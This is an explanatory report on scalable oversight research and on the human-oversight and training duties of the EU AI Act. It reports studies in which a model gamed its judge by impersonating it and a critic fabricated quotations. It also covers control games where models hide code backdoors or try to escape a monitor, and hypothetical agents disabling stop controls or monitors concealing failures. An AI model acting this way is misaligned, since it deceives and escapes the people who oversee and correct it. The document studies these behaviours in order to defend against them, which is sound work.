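In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get good answers out of an unreliable model. They chose tasks on which the model did better than untrained people but worse than experts, a design called sandwiching. Some participants answered exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Others answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Both groups could ask the model anything they liked in a chat, but it often made mistakes.

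| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Only ten people took part in the experiment, and the researchers left out two who did unusually well without help. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in real scalable oversight. The model made people more accurate but also more confident, sometimes too confident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

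Early debate experiments had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, probably in part because they could quote relevant passages. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the gains were smaller or disappeared. The graders in the honesty experiment face this harder case because they already have the whole plan.

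Many of these experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But a capable model allowed to choose its own answer might be wrong much less often, so this comparison can make debate look better than it is.

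### Four games and a 400-point gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much stronger a model can become before a weaker one can no longer oversee it. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tried to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tried to defeat it.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

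1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker side should win 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. The estimates below assume that Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's. With that gap, voters would prefer the Guard's answer about 9% of the time, but the Guard's chance of winning a game depends on how much general ability helps in that game.

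| Game | What happens | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | One model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another inspects the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

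Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from trend lines fitted to the games. They also allowed for intermediate steps, in which the first Guard oversees a slightly stronger model that then becomes the Guard for an even stronger one. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each have an 80% chance of success, both would succeed only 64% of the time.

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

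The trends are more encouraging for debate than the 51.7% result. On the main set of questions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But in Backdoor Code, general ability helped the model hiding the backdoor more than the one inspecting the code, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

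Only debate is a method for producing a training signal. The other games are closer to monitoring a model that is trying to do harm. The researchers also instructed the models to deceive, so the percentages are weak evidence about how often oversight of a future system would fail.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy. In both, a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model that saw the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In debate, a critic running on the same strong model first agreed or disagreed with the solution, and both then argued over two rounds. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the test ARC-AGI-2, so they could check every verdict.

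They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because it never catches an error.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
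| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The first result depended partly on the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points when they were simpler. In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Developers probably need this improvement most, because approving a wrong solution in training rewards the model for its mistake.

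Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict after consultancy, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of the cases reviewed. After debate, it did so in only 31% and otherwise tended to summarise the arguments. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

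Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and the later speeches made no measurable difference. This result supports AI-written critiques more than the long exchanges in debate theory.

The weakest judges may do better when models resolve their disagreements together than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models worked through their disagreements step by step and the judge checked the consensus. Compared with debate, this format improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger groups. The figures come from only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

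### Training a model with debate

Judging finished answers more accurately does not guarantee better training, because a model may still learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate prevents reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third version replaced the judge with an automatic answer check, to show roughly how well training could go.

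Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy took longer to reach its peak but then stayed there.

The highest accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the answer check. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training with the answer check, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer training a model to design honesty experiments would have no answer key, so it could not tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

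Without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, accuracy returned almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Later speeches may therefore matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues found when they tested finished answers, at least with a weak judge.

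Debate does not always prevent reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the mathematics problems in that experiment were easier, so the model had less left to learn.

### Human judges

Scalable oversight was originally meant to help human supervisors, but few of the recent experiments use human judges. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

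Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so it did correct some people, but more than 40% still chose the wrong statement, when guessing would have given 50%. When a consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

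The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on these claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for people but doubtful for weaker models. The difference may arise because these two models already answered most questions correctly, which left fewer mistakes for debate to correct.

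### Weak-to-strong training on a larger model

Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a strong model can outperform the weaker one that labelled its training questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI improve this way of training. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier techniques and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97. Their best technique recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two kinds of task they had not used to develop it.

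Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the leading techniques on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they report that the score improved by half a point, which was within random variation. The technique uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak model's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to help. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences might work. They tried only one technique, so the result does not rule out the approach, but it shows that success on small models may not carry over to more capable ones.

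In August 2026, Anthropic reported a different test in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training to correct faults in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet's training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet had access to its attempts' benchmark scores, so the test did not measure whether a weaker model can judge work it does not understand.

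### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these experiments, like the weak-to-strong tests, rely on known answers, but there is no known answer against which to judge a plan for an honesty experiment. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective check, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. A critic might still help by pointing to a specific flaw that the graders can recognise, but Elasky and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

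Model judges are also an imperfect substitute for people. The judge and the solver in the Google DeepMind experiment had similar designs and training, and a person supervising a far more capable AI might make different kinds of mistakes. But using model judges may be realistic in one respect, because developers could well use each generation of models to judge the next.

These experiments also don't show what would happen if a model had its own reasons to deceive its judge. Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because correct answers were rewarded more. They call this a relatively mild test.

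### Do developers use these methods?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, states that there is "no documented case" of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. A developer could be using such a protocol without disclosing it publicly.

The claim also depends on what counts as scalable oversight. AI feedback is common. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses it, and Elasky and colleagues report that training for tasks such as creative writing and experiment design relies heavily on ratings from experts, models or both. But using a model to score answers does not by itself make the scores reliable on work the model cannot assess. In the ordinary version of Google DeepMind's experiment, a model gave this kind of feedback, and the solver learned to fool it. Debate was the part of the experiment designed to help a judge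 assess a model stronger than itself.

OpenAI has come closest to a documented exception. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code. Human trainers inserted bugs into the code and described them, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found the inserted bug. In tests, trainers preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by an unaided person more than 60% of the time.

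OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was "beginning the work" of adding similar critics to the process people use to label training data. If it finished that work, it has used AI-written critiques in production, and the claim in *Comprehension Audits* is too broad. But the announcement is evidence only of a plan. OpenAI also warned that the critic sometimes invented bugs and led trainers into mistakes, and that the answers used to train it were fairly short.

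Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published experiments with scalable oversight on capable models, but these do not show that either company used it to train a released model. Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4 used production infrastructure and found no clear benefit. Kenton and colleagues describe their results as an encouraging early step.

### What the methods cost

Judging a solution ordinarily takes two model runs, one to write the solution and one to judge it. A single critique adds a third run, and the full debate that Elasky and colleagues tested adds four speeches. The later speeches did not improve the verdicts, so a developer that only wants to label finished answers can skip them and avoid most of the added runs.

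Training with debate is slower too. In the Google DeepMind experiment, only about half of each batch of examples trained the solver, because the rest trained the critic. To keep training stable, the researchers also cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. One model played both roles, which may have made each harder to learn, but two separate models would have taken twice the memory to store. Kenton and colleagues add that debate makes the software more complex and training generally harder.

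Human judges are also expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say human time is typically one of the most expensive resources, so they calculated how little of a debate a judge needs to read. But they measured this in bits, and a person may need a long time to understand even a short statement. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants earned at least $20 an hour, so five minutes on one story question cost at least $1.67. Having four people vote on the answer cost about $6.67. Judges with specialist knowledge would presumably charge more.

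For mathematics and much programming, a developer can avoid these costs by checking answers automatically, which also gave the best results in Google DeepMind's experiment. Debate is more useful for tasks where no such check exists, and Kenton and colleagues plan to test it on those next.

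## How do the two differ, and can one do the work of the other?

Human oversight and scalable oversight cannot replace each other. Good supervision in training can make a model more reliable, but it does not give anyone the power to reject an output or stop a product. Human oversight gives people that power, but it does not correct the scores the model learned from. Techniques from scalable oversight research could still help people oversee a system in use, especially if they cannot judge its outputs unaided.

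| | Human oversight (Article 14) | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While an organisation uses the system | Chiefly during training |
| What it covers | A high-risk AI system and its outputs | A model's answers to training tasks |
| Who oversees | People whom the deployer assigns | A judge: a person, often with AI help, or another model |
| What the verdict changes | An output, or whether the system keeps running | The model's weights, and so its later answers |
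| What it assumes about human competence | A trained person with enough time and information can recognise a bad output | People cannot reliably judge the output unaided |
| Which failure it targets | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Training that rewards work which only looks good |
| What counts as success | Harm becomes rarer and less severe | Feedback is as good as a fully informed person would give |

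Whether each kind of oversight needs help from the other depends largely on what it assumes about human competence. The bank's recruiters can judge CVs for themselves, so the bank has little need for debate. If it bought a system whose outputs no recruiter could assess, recruiters could still override the system but wouldn't know when they should.

### Either kind without the other

Two invented lending products show that the two kinds of oversight are independent.

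The first is a credit-scoring tool that a company trains on 200,000 past loans. The records show whether each borrower repaid, so the model learns from actual outcomes and no judge has to assess its answers. The company explains what each score measures, warns that the tool is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and provides controls for overriding a score and stopping the tool. The lender assigns trained loan officers who have the time and authority to use these controls, and in tests they catch bad scores. This tool can meet Article 14 even though nobody uses debate, AI-written critiques or any other scalable oversight method. Its training sample may still be biased, because the records don't show whether applicants whom lenders refused would have repaid, but a better judge would not supply the missing data.

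The second product uses a language model that another company trained through debate to assess loan applications. A critic challenged the model's assessments during training, which made the judge's verdicts more accurate. But the finished product sends each refusal immediately, and the lender's staff see only monthly totals. They cannot override a refusal or stop the product. It therefore fails Article 14, which, as Bauer puts it, requires that a human "be able to override", though not that one be present.

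The second product might nevertheless make fewer mistakes. Suppose each product handles 10,000 applications a month, and the credit-scoring tool is wrong in 4% of cases and the language model in 1%. The first lender's officers would have to correct 300 of their tool's 400 errors, without introducing any of their own, to match the second product's 100. Greater accuracy could justify lighter oversight measures, since Article 14 ties the measures to the risks, but it could not justify having none. The law is also meant to address the risks that remain, and no one can help the 100 people affected by the second product's errors.

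Training also cannot prepare a model for every situation. Shah and colleagues expect that good but limited oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case, but may miss rare failures, particularly in situations unlike those in training. If banks changed the layout of their statements and the second product began to misread them, the product's excellent training record would not help the lender stop it.

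### Where research on the two overlaps

Some researchers apply ideas from scalable oversight to systems in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that much scalable oversight research uses oversight to produce training signals, whereas after deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The paper studies the second setting, with a person questioning a fixed model and checking the details it supplies.

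In one of its examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements chosen at random, such as whether a speaker has two talks at once. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough have passed. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, however persuasively the model defends the schedule. Twenty such checks would find it about 64% of the time.

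With more checks, the organiser catches more bad schedules but is also more likely to reject a good one by mistake. If the organiser wrongly fails 2% of checks that should pass, a good schedule passes all 20 only about 67% of the time. The paper proves limits on both kinds of error, given assumptions about how reliably people check. Its simulations used a second model in place of the person, so they do not show how reliable people would be.

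Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "judge" or "reward model" for an AI that scores another model's work during training, and "monitor" for one that watches the model after deployment. Both do work that would cost too much for people to do every time. A judge's low score changes the model being trained, whereas a monitor's alert can lead to an audit, a shutdown or the replacement of a suspicious action with a safer one.

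Using the same checker for both jobs may be unwise. A model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour from that monitor instead of stopping it. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that developers generally use different techniques to train a model and to check the result. A monitor used heavily in training might later give the bank false confidence.

Human oversight can also lead to an AI system being retrained. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report for a particular patient. Systemic oversight involves looking for problems across many cases, and can lead to the system being redesigned or retrained. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties and may order retraining.

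Retraining does not turn systemic oversight into scalable oversight. If the bank's monthly review shows that its CV tool marks down applicants with career gaps, recruiters can label a new set of applications correctly and the provider can retrain the tool on them. The provider needs scalable oversight only if the recruiters cannot tell which labels are correct.

### Could AI help people meet Article 14?

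A provider might add a model that criticises each ranking, or a monitor that alerts the recruiter to suspicious ones. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". This wording can be read narrowly or broadly.

On the narrow reading, people must do the overseeing themselves, and interface tools such as a dashboard or a stop button only show them information and carry out their commands. But a monitor that decides which outputs are acceptable does part of the overseer's job. If it clears 990 of 1,000 rankings and the recruiter sees only the other ten, arguably no person has overseen the 990.

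On the broad reading, the law requires people to be in effective control but does not restrict the help they receive. The word "including" suggests that interface tools are only one example of what a provider can supply. A critique that points out an overlooked qualification helps the recruiter detect anomalies and interpret the ranking, two abilities that Article 14 requires. Gaube and colleagues also allow for technological support in their definition of human oversight. In their medical example, software flags possible misdiagnoses and a senior radiologist audits the decisions.

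The broad reading is more convincing when AI informs the overseer, because otherwise the law would forbid help that makes oversight more effective. The narrow reading is stronger when AI replaces the overseer's judgement. In cases between these, much would depend on what the person does with the monitor. A recruiter who can change the alert settings, checks a sample of the cleared rankings and tests the monitor with planted errors has a reasonable claim to be overseeing the whole system, and a stronger one than a recruiter who only answers alerts.

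The evidence on whether such help works is mixed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. Si and colleagues found that language models' explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A provider would therefore have to test an AI critic with real overseers before relying on it to meet Article 14.

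Training could also help. In an experiment described in the same paper, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. People with limited time also found these solutions easier to check. The maker of a CV tool might similarly train it to write explanations that a busy recruiter can verify. This is probably the most direct way supervision during training could support Article 14, though the tool would still need its override and stop controls.

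An overseer also needs some independence from the AI. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of danger gradually comes to match the system's. Even the clinician's decision to override an alert partly depends on what they have learned from the system. A monitor could have the same effect on a recruiter. If it runs on the same language model as the CV tool, it may also miss the same good applicants. Gaube and colleagues add that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

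A monitor might even fail to report bad behaviour because it is misaligned. Shah and colleagues suggest testing for this with artificial failures that the monitor cannot distinguish from real ones, for example by making small changes to real data. A misaligned monitor would have to stay silent very consistently to conceal a problem, because reporting only half of the real failures could still be enough to expose it.

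Detailed records from a monitor are not enough to establish compliance with Article 14 either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that structured records can be evidence of oversight, but that keeping them does not fulfil the duty. A log might show that the CV tool sent a rejection at 14:02, but it is poor evidence that the recruiter could have intervened effectively unless it also shows what the recruiter could see and do at that time.

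### Agents that act faster than people can review

AI agents make these questions harder. Suppose the bank's recruitment agent reads applications, answers questions, arranges interviews and sends rejections, taking 6,000 actions a day. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds on each action would need 50 hours to review one day's work. The recruiter could review a weekly summary instead, but by then the agent would already have sent the rejections.

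The European Commission has said that the Act's existing rules for models and systems also apply to agents, so an agent used for recruitment will need human oversight once the high-risk rules apply. But the Commission has not explained how people should oversee an agent that acts this quickly, and in an FAQ available in April 2026 it described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

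A stop button may not be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an automatic emergency switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after the agent has sent a payment or an email. Stopping can also be dangerous. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, which needs to steer differently, not just stop its current steering action.

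Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough if they are irreversible and leave an unacceptable risk. In those cases, the agent should ask for confirmation first, and the deployer should be able to adjust how much the agent does alone. For instance, a lending agent could refer an application to a person when the credit score is close to the cut-off. While it waits, the agent can hold that decision and anything that depends on it, and continue with other applications.

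They also recommend putting some limits outside the model. An agent that summarises emails needs to read them but not send or delete them, so the software connecting it to the inbox should offer only the reading function, whatever instructions the agent receives. The Act's preamble supports this approach. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, systems should, where appropriate, have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The system should also respond to its human operator.

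### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues favour setting limits in advance, as part of what they call anticipatory oversight. A person writes a "normative agenda" of rules, values and constraints, including the conditions under which the agent must ask for help. The agent works within it, and the person later inspects the agent's actions and revises the agenda.

Their example is an agent that manages email for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. The head might tell it to protect unpublished work, decline unimportant meetings and refer uncertain cases. An inspection might then show that it has repeatedly declined a student's requests for supervision. Each refusal seemed minor, but together they have cut the student off. The head can then give supervision requests priority over other meetings.

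Baum and colleagues match the parts of this process to abilities in Article 14(4). Inspecting what the agent did helps people understand and monitor it. Expressing the agenda as reasons helps them interpret the agent's choices, and revising the agenda helps them override or stop it. This last connection is the weakest, because revising a rule for future cases does not reverse a rejection the agent has already made. Their proposal therefore keeps real-time intervention, with tripwires and uncertainty thresholds that determine when the agent hands a case to a person.

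The deployer would normally write the agenda and inspect the results, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow the agenda and keep usable records. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider under Article 25.

The person also risks becoming what Nannini and colleagues, citing a legal analysis by Fink, call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. Baum and colleagues respond by distinguishing blame from an obligation to explain. The research-group head would owe the student an explanation, but would not deserve blame if the agenda and inspections had been reasonable. If the way the provider built the agent caused it to ignore a reasonable agenda, the provider would have to answer too.

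The proposal is a philosophical account and has not been tested. The person may leave something important out of the agenda, the software may fail to implement the agenda, the agent may not follow it, or nobody may read the records. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and scheduled inspections could create an illusion of control, and that the work takes considerable time. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current systems cannot support it, organisations should postpone using those agents.

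Nannini and colleagues take a similarly strict view, arguing that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour changes during use in ways that no one can trace. Their April 2026 paper treats the relevant requirements as already binding, but these do not yet apply.

For Baum and Laux, anticipatory involvement concerns a live process in a particular setting, and people can revise it in light of what the system does there. A developer that trains a general-purpose model by debate before release is therefore designing the model rather than overseeing the bank's use of it, even though training also shapes an agent's behaviour in advance. The training could still make an agent better at following the bank's agenda.

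### A third meaning: not undermining oversight

Oversight also features in descriptions of how a model should behave. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI when Claude's aims conflict, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to be able to correct. This is a disposition Anthropic wants the model to have, whereas Article 14 concerns what people can do with a system and scalable oversight concerns how to judge a model's work.

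Whether a model is disposed to evade oversight matters to both kinds of oversight. An agent with access to the bank's computers might disable its own stop control to finish a task. Nannini and colleagues describe two ways training could make such behaviour more likely. The training data may contain examples of people, organisations or AI systems evading oversight, or reinforcement learning may reward a model for evading its human or automated graders. The model might then evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it.

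Better judges could reduce the second danger by rewarding a model less often for fooling them. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the critic stopped the solver from benefiting when it impersonated its judge. This result does not show that the solver would leave a stop button alone, which is a different behaviour in a different setting. Nannini and colleagues therefore want oversight to rely on constraints outside the model as well as on instructions. If the bank's agent can disable its stop control, its provider has a problem under Article 14 even if the agent has never tried to do so.

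## Does any part of the AI Act reach how a model is supervised in training?

Several parts of the AI Act apply to training, but none specifies how a developer must score a model's answers. Providers must document how they trained their models, meet quality standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems, and reduce certain risks that bad training can cause. They may use scalable oversight to do this, but the Act doesn't require it.

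### The case for Article 14

Article 14 can seem to govern training. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be "designed and developed" so that people can oversee them effectively, and developing a system built on a language model normally includes training. Recital 73, the passage on human oversight in the Act's preamble, strengthens that impression by calling, where appropriate, for constraints that the system cannot override and for a system that is "responsive to the human operator" (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 73*).

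Suppose the graders who trained the bank's recruitment agent gave it a high score whenever it finished a task, and never checked whether it had obeyed a request to pause. The agent might then keep sending rejections after a recruiter has told it to wait. The recruiter cannot oversee it effectively because of how it was scored in training, and the provider might have to retrain it before lawfully selling it. The argument is that if training determines whether a system responds to people, a law that requires responsive systems must also cover the supervision of training.

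In this example, Article 14 gives the provider a reason to change its training, but doesn't require it to. Paragraph 1 concerns oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", and the five abilities in paragraph 4 all belong to people who oversee the finished system. The provider could leave the model's weights alone and add a pause control to the email software that stops all messages, whatever the model writes. If recruiters can then oversee the agent effectively, the provider has complied, even though the graders' scores were as bad as before. Article 14 would also treat two agents with identical behaviour and controls the same way, even if one had learned from debate and the other from hurried ratings.

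Recital 73 cannot fill this gap. A recital explains a rule and helps courts interpret it, but does not itself create a duty. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research (2025), cites Court of Justice judgments, the earliest from 1998, that a recital cannot displace the provisions of the law it introduces. Recital 73 also does not mention training. It calls for constraints that the system cannot override, but these are probably easier to build outside the model, because training only makes a behaviour more or less likely. Its call for the system to respond to the human operator is a stronger basis for arguing that it covers training, since training affects whether a model follows instructions. But the provider can choose how to achieve that responsiveness.

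### Risk management and training data

The other requirements for high-risk systems start to apply on the same dates as Article 14. The Omnibus amended Article 10, on data, but left Articles 9 and 15 and Annex IV unchanged.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout a system's lifecycle. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, as far as technically feasible, eliminate or reduce them through the system's design and development. Before selling the system, the provider also has to test it against metrics and thresholds that the provider set beforehand.

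If the CV tool wrote a short summary of each applicant, and its graders preferred confident summaries to accurate ones, the tool could learn to invent qualifications. Article 9 would require the provider to address that risk. Better grading might be the best way, but the provider could also remove the summaries. The testing rule also works only if someone can measure the fault. A tester can compare a summary with the CV, but nobody has a reliable metric for work such as the honesty experiment, and Article 9 contains no special rule for work that testers cannot judge.

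Article 10 comes closest to regulating the training signal. It applies to high-risk systems that providers develop by training models with data, and its data management rules expressly cover annotation and labelling. Suppose recruiters label 20,000 old applications as suitable or unsuitable, and the provider uses these labels as the training signal for the CV tool. The provider has to consider what the labels are supposed to measure, examine them for bias and take suitable measures against any it finds. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

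This standard could affect how the provider supervises training. If recruiters made half as many mistakes when shown an AI-written critique of each label, and the critiques were cheap, an authority might argue that labels made without them were not as free of errors as possible. Because Article 10 leaves the provider to decide how to meet its standard for the data, the provider could reply that it had achieved the same accuracy by having a second recruiter check each label.

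Article 10 applies less clearly to reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores answers as the model produces them. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which describes these scores fairly well. But Article 10 sets its standards for data sets, and a provider could argue that a stream of new scores is not a data set. The Act also does not spell out how far Article 10 covers earlier training when a provider buys its language model from another company, and the provider may know little about the feedback used in that training.

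The Omnibus also moved the rule on using sensitive personal data to correct bias into a new Article 4a. The provider of the CV tool could, as an exception, use data on applicants' ethnicity to check its labels for bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It would have to protect the data and delete them once it had corrected the bias. This could help a provider find a pattern in its graders' mistakes, but only if it can already recognise a mistake.

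### When a system learns from its overseers

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. If a system continues to learn after it reaches the market, the article also requires its provider to develop it in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

A CV tool that learns from recruiters' choices could easily create a feedback loop. Suppose it wrongly puts 100 applicants with career gaps near the bottom of its lists, and 40 of them are good candidates. The recruiters spot ten of the 40 and invite them. If the tool treats everyone they did not invite as unsuitable, it learns from 30 wrong labels, all of which support its original bias. The recruiters are overseers under Article 14, but their decisions also train the tool, so any automation bias affects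 its later rankings as well as the recruiters' current decisions.

The provider has to address this loop. It could stop the tool from learning during use, or train it only on applications that recruiters assessed without seeing the ranking. Neither remedy is scalable oversight in the strict sense, because recruiters can judge CVs unaided if they take the time. The loop would be harder to break if recruiters needed the tool's help to judge a CV.

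Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. This rule does not cover the honest grading mistakes that scalable oversight is meant to reduce. The general accuracy requirement might cover them if they made the finished system too inaccurate for its purpose.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. The provider has to describe the methods and steps it used in development, what the system is designed to optimise for and, where relevant, its training techniques and labelling procedures. A provider that trained its tool with debate would have to document this, and so would a provider whose labels all came from one recruiter. Annex IV itself would not require the second provider to have anyone else label the data. Under the Omnibus, smaller companies can give this information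 in a simplified form.

Another rule added by the Omnibus explicitly mentions training. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply even if the provider never intended this use, where the system's design, training or other features make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result. It does not apply if the system has adequate safeguards that reliably prevent such material. A provider could therefore train the model to refuse, filter its outputs, or do both.

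### Duties for general-purpose models

The companies that do most of the research on scalable oversight train general-purpose models, so Chapter V matters more to them than the high-risk rules. The duties in Chapter V have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model. Annex XI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, lists what the documentation must contain. Section 1 applies to all general-purpose models except certain open-source ones that Article 53 exempts. It requires the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a model trained by debate, this would presumably include the rule that one debater gains what the other loses.

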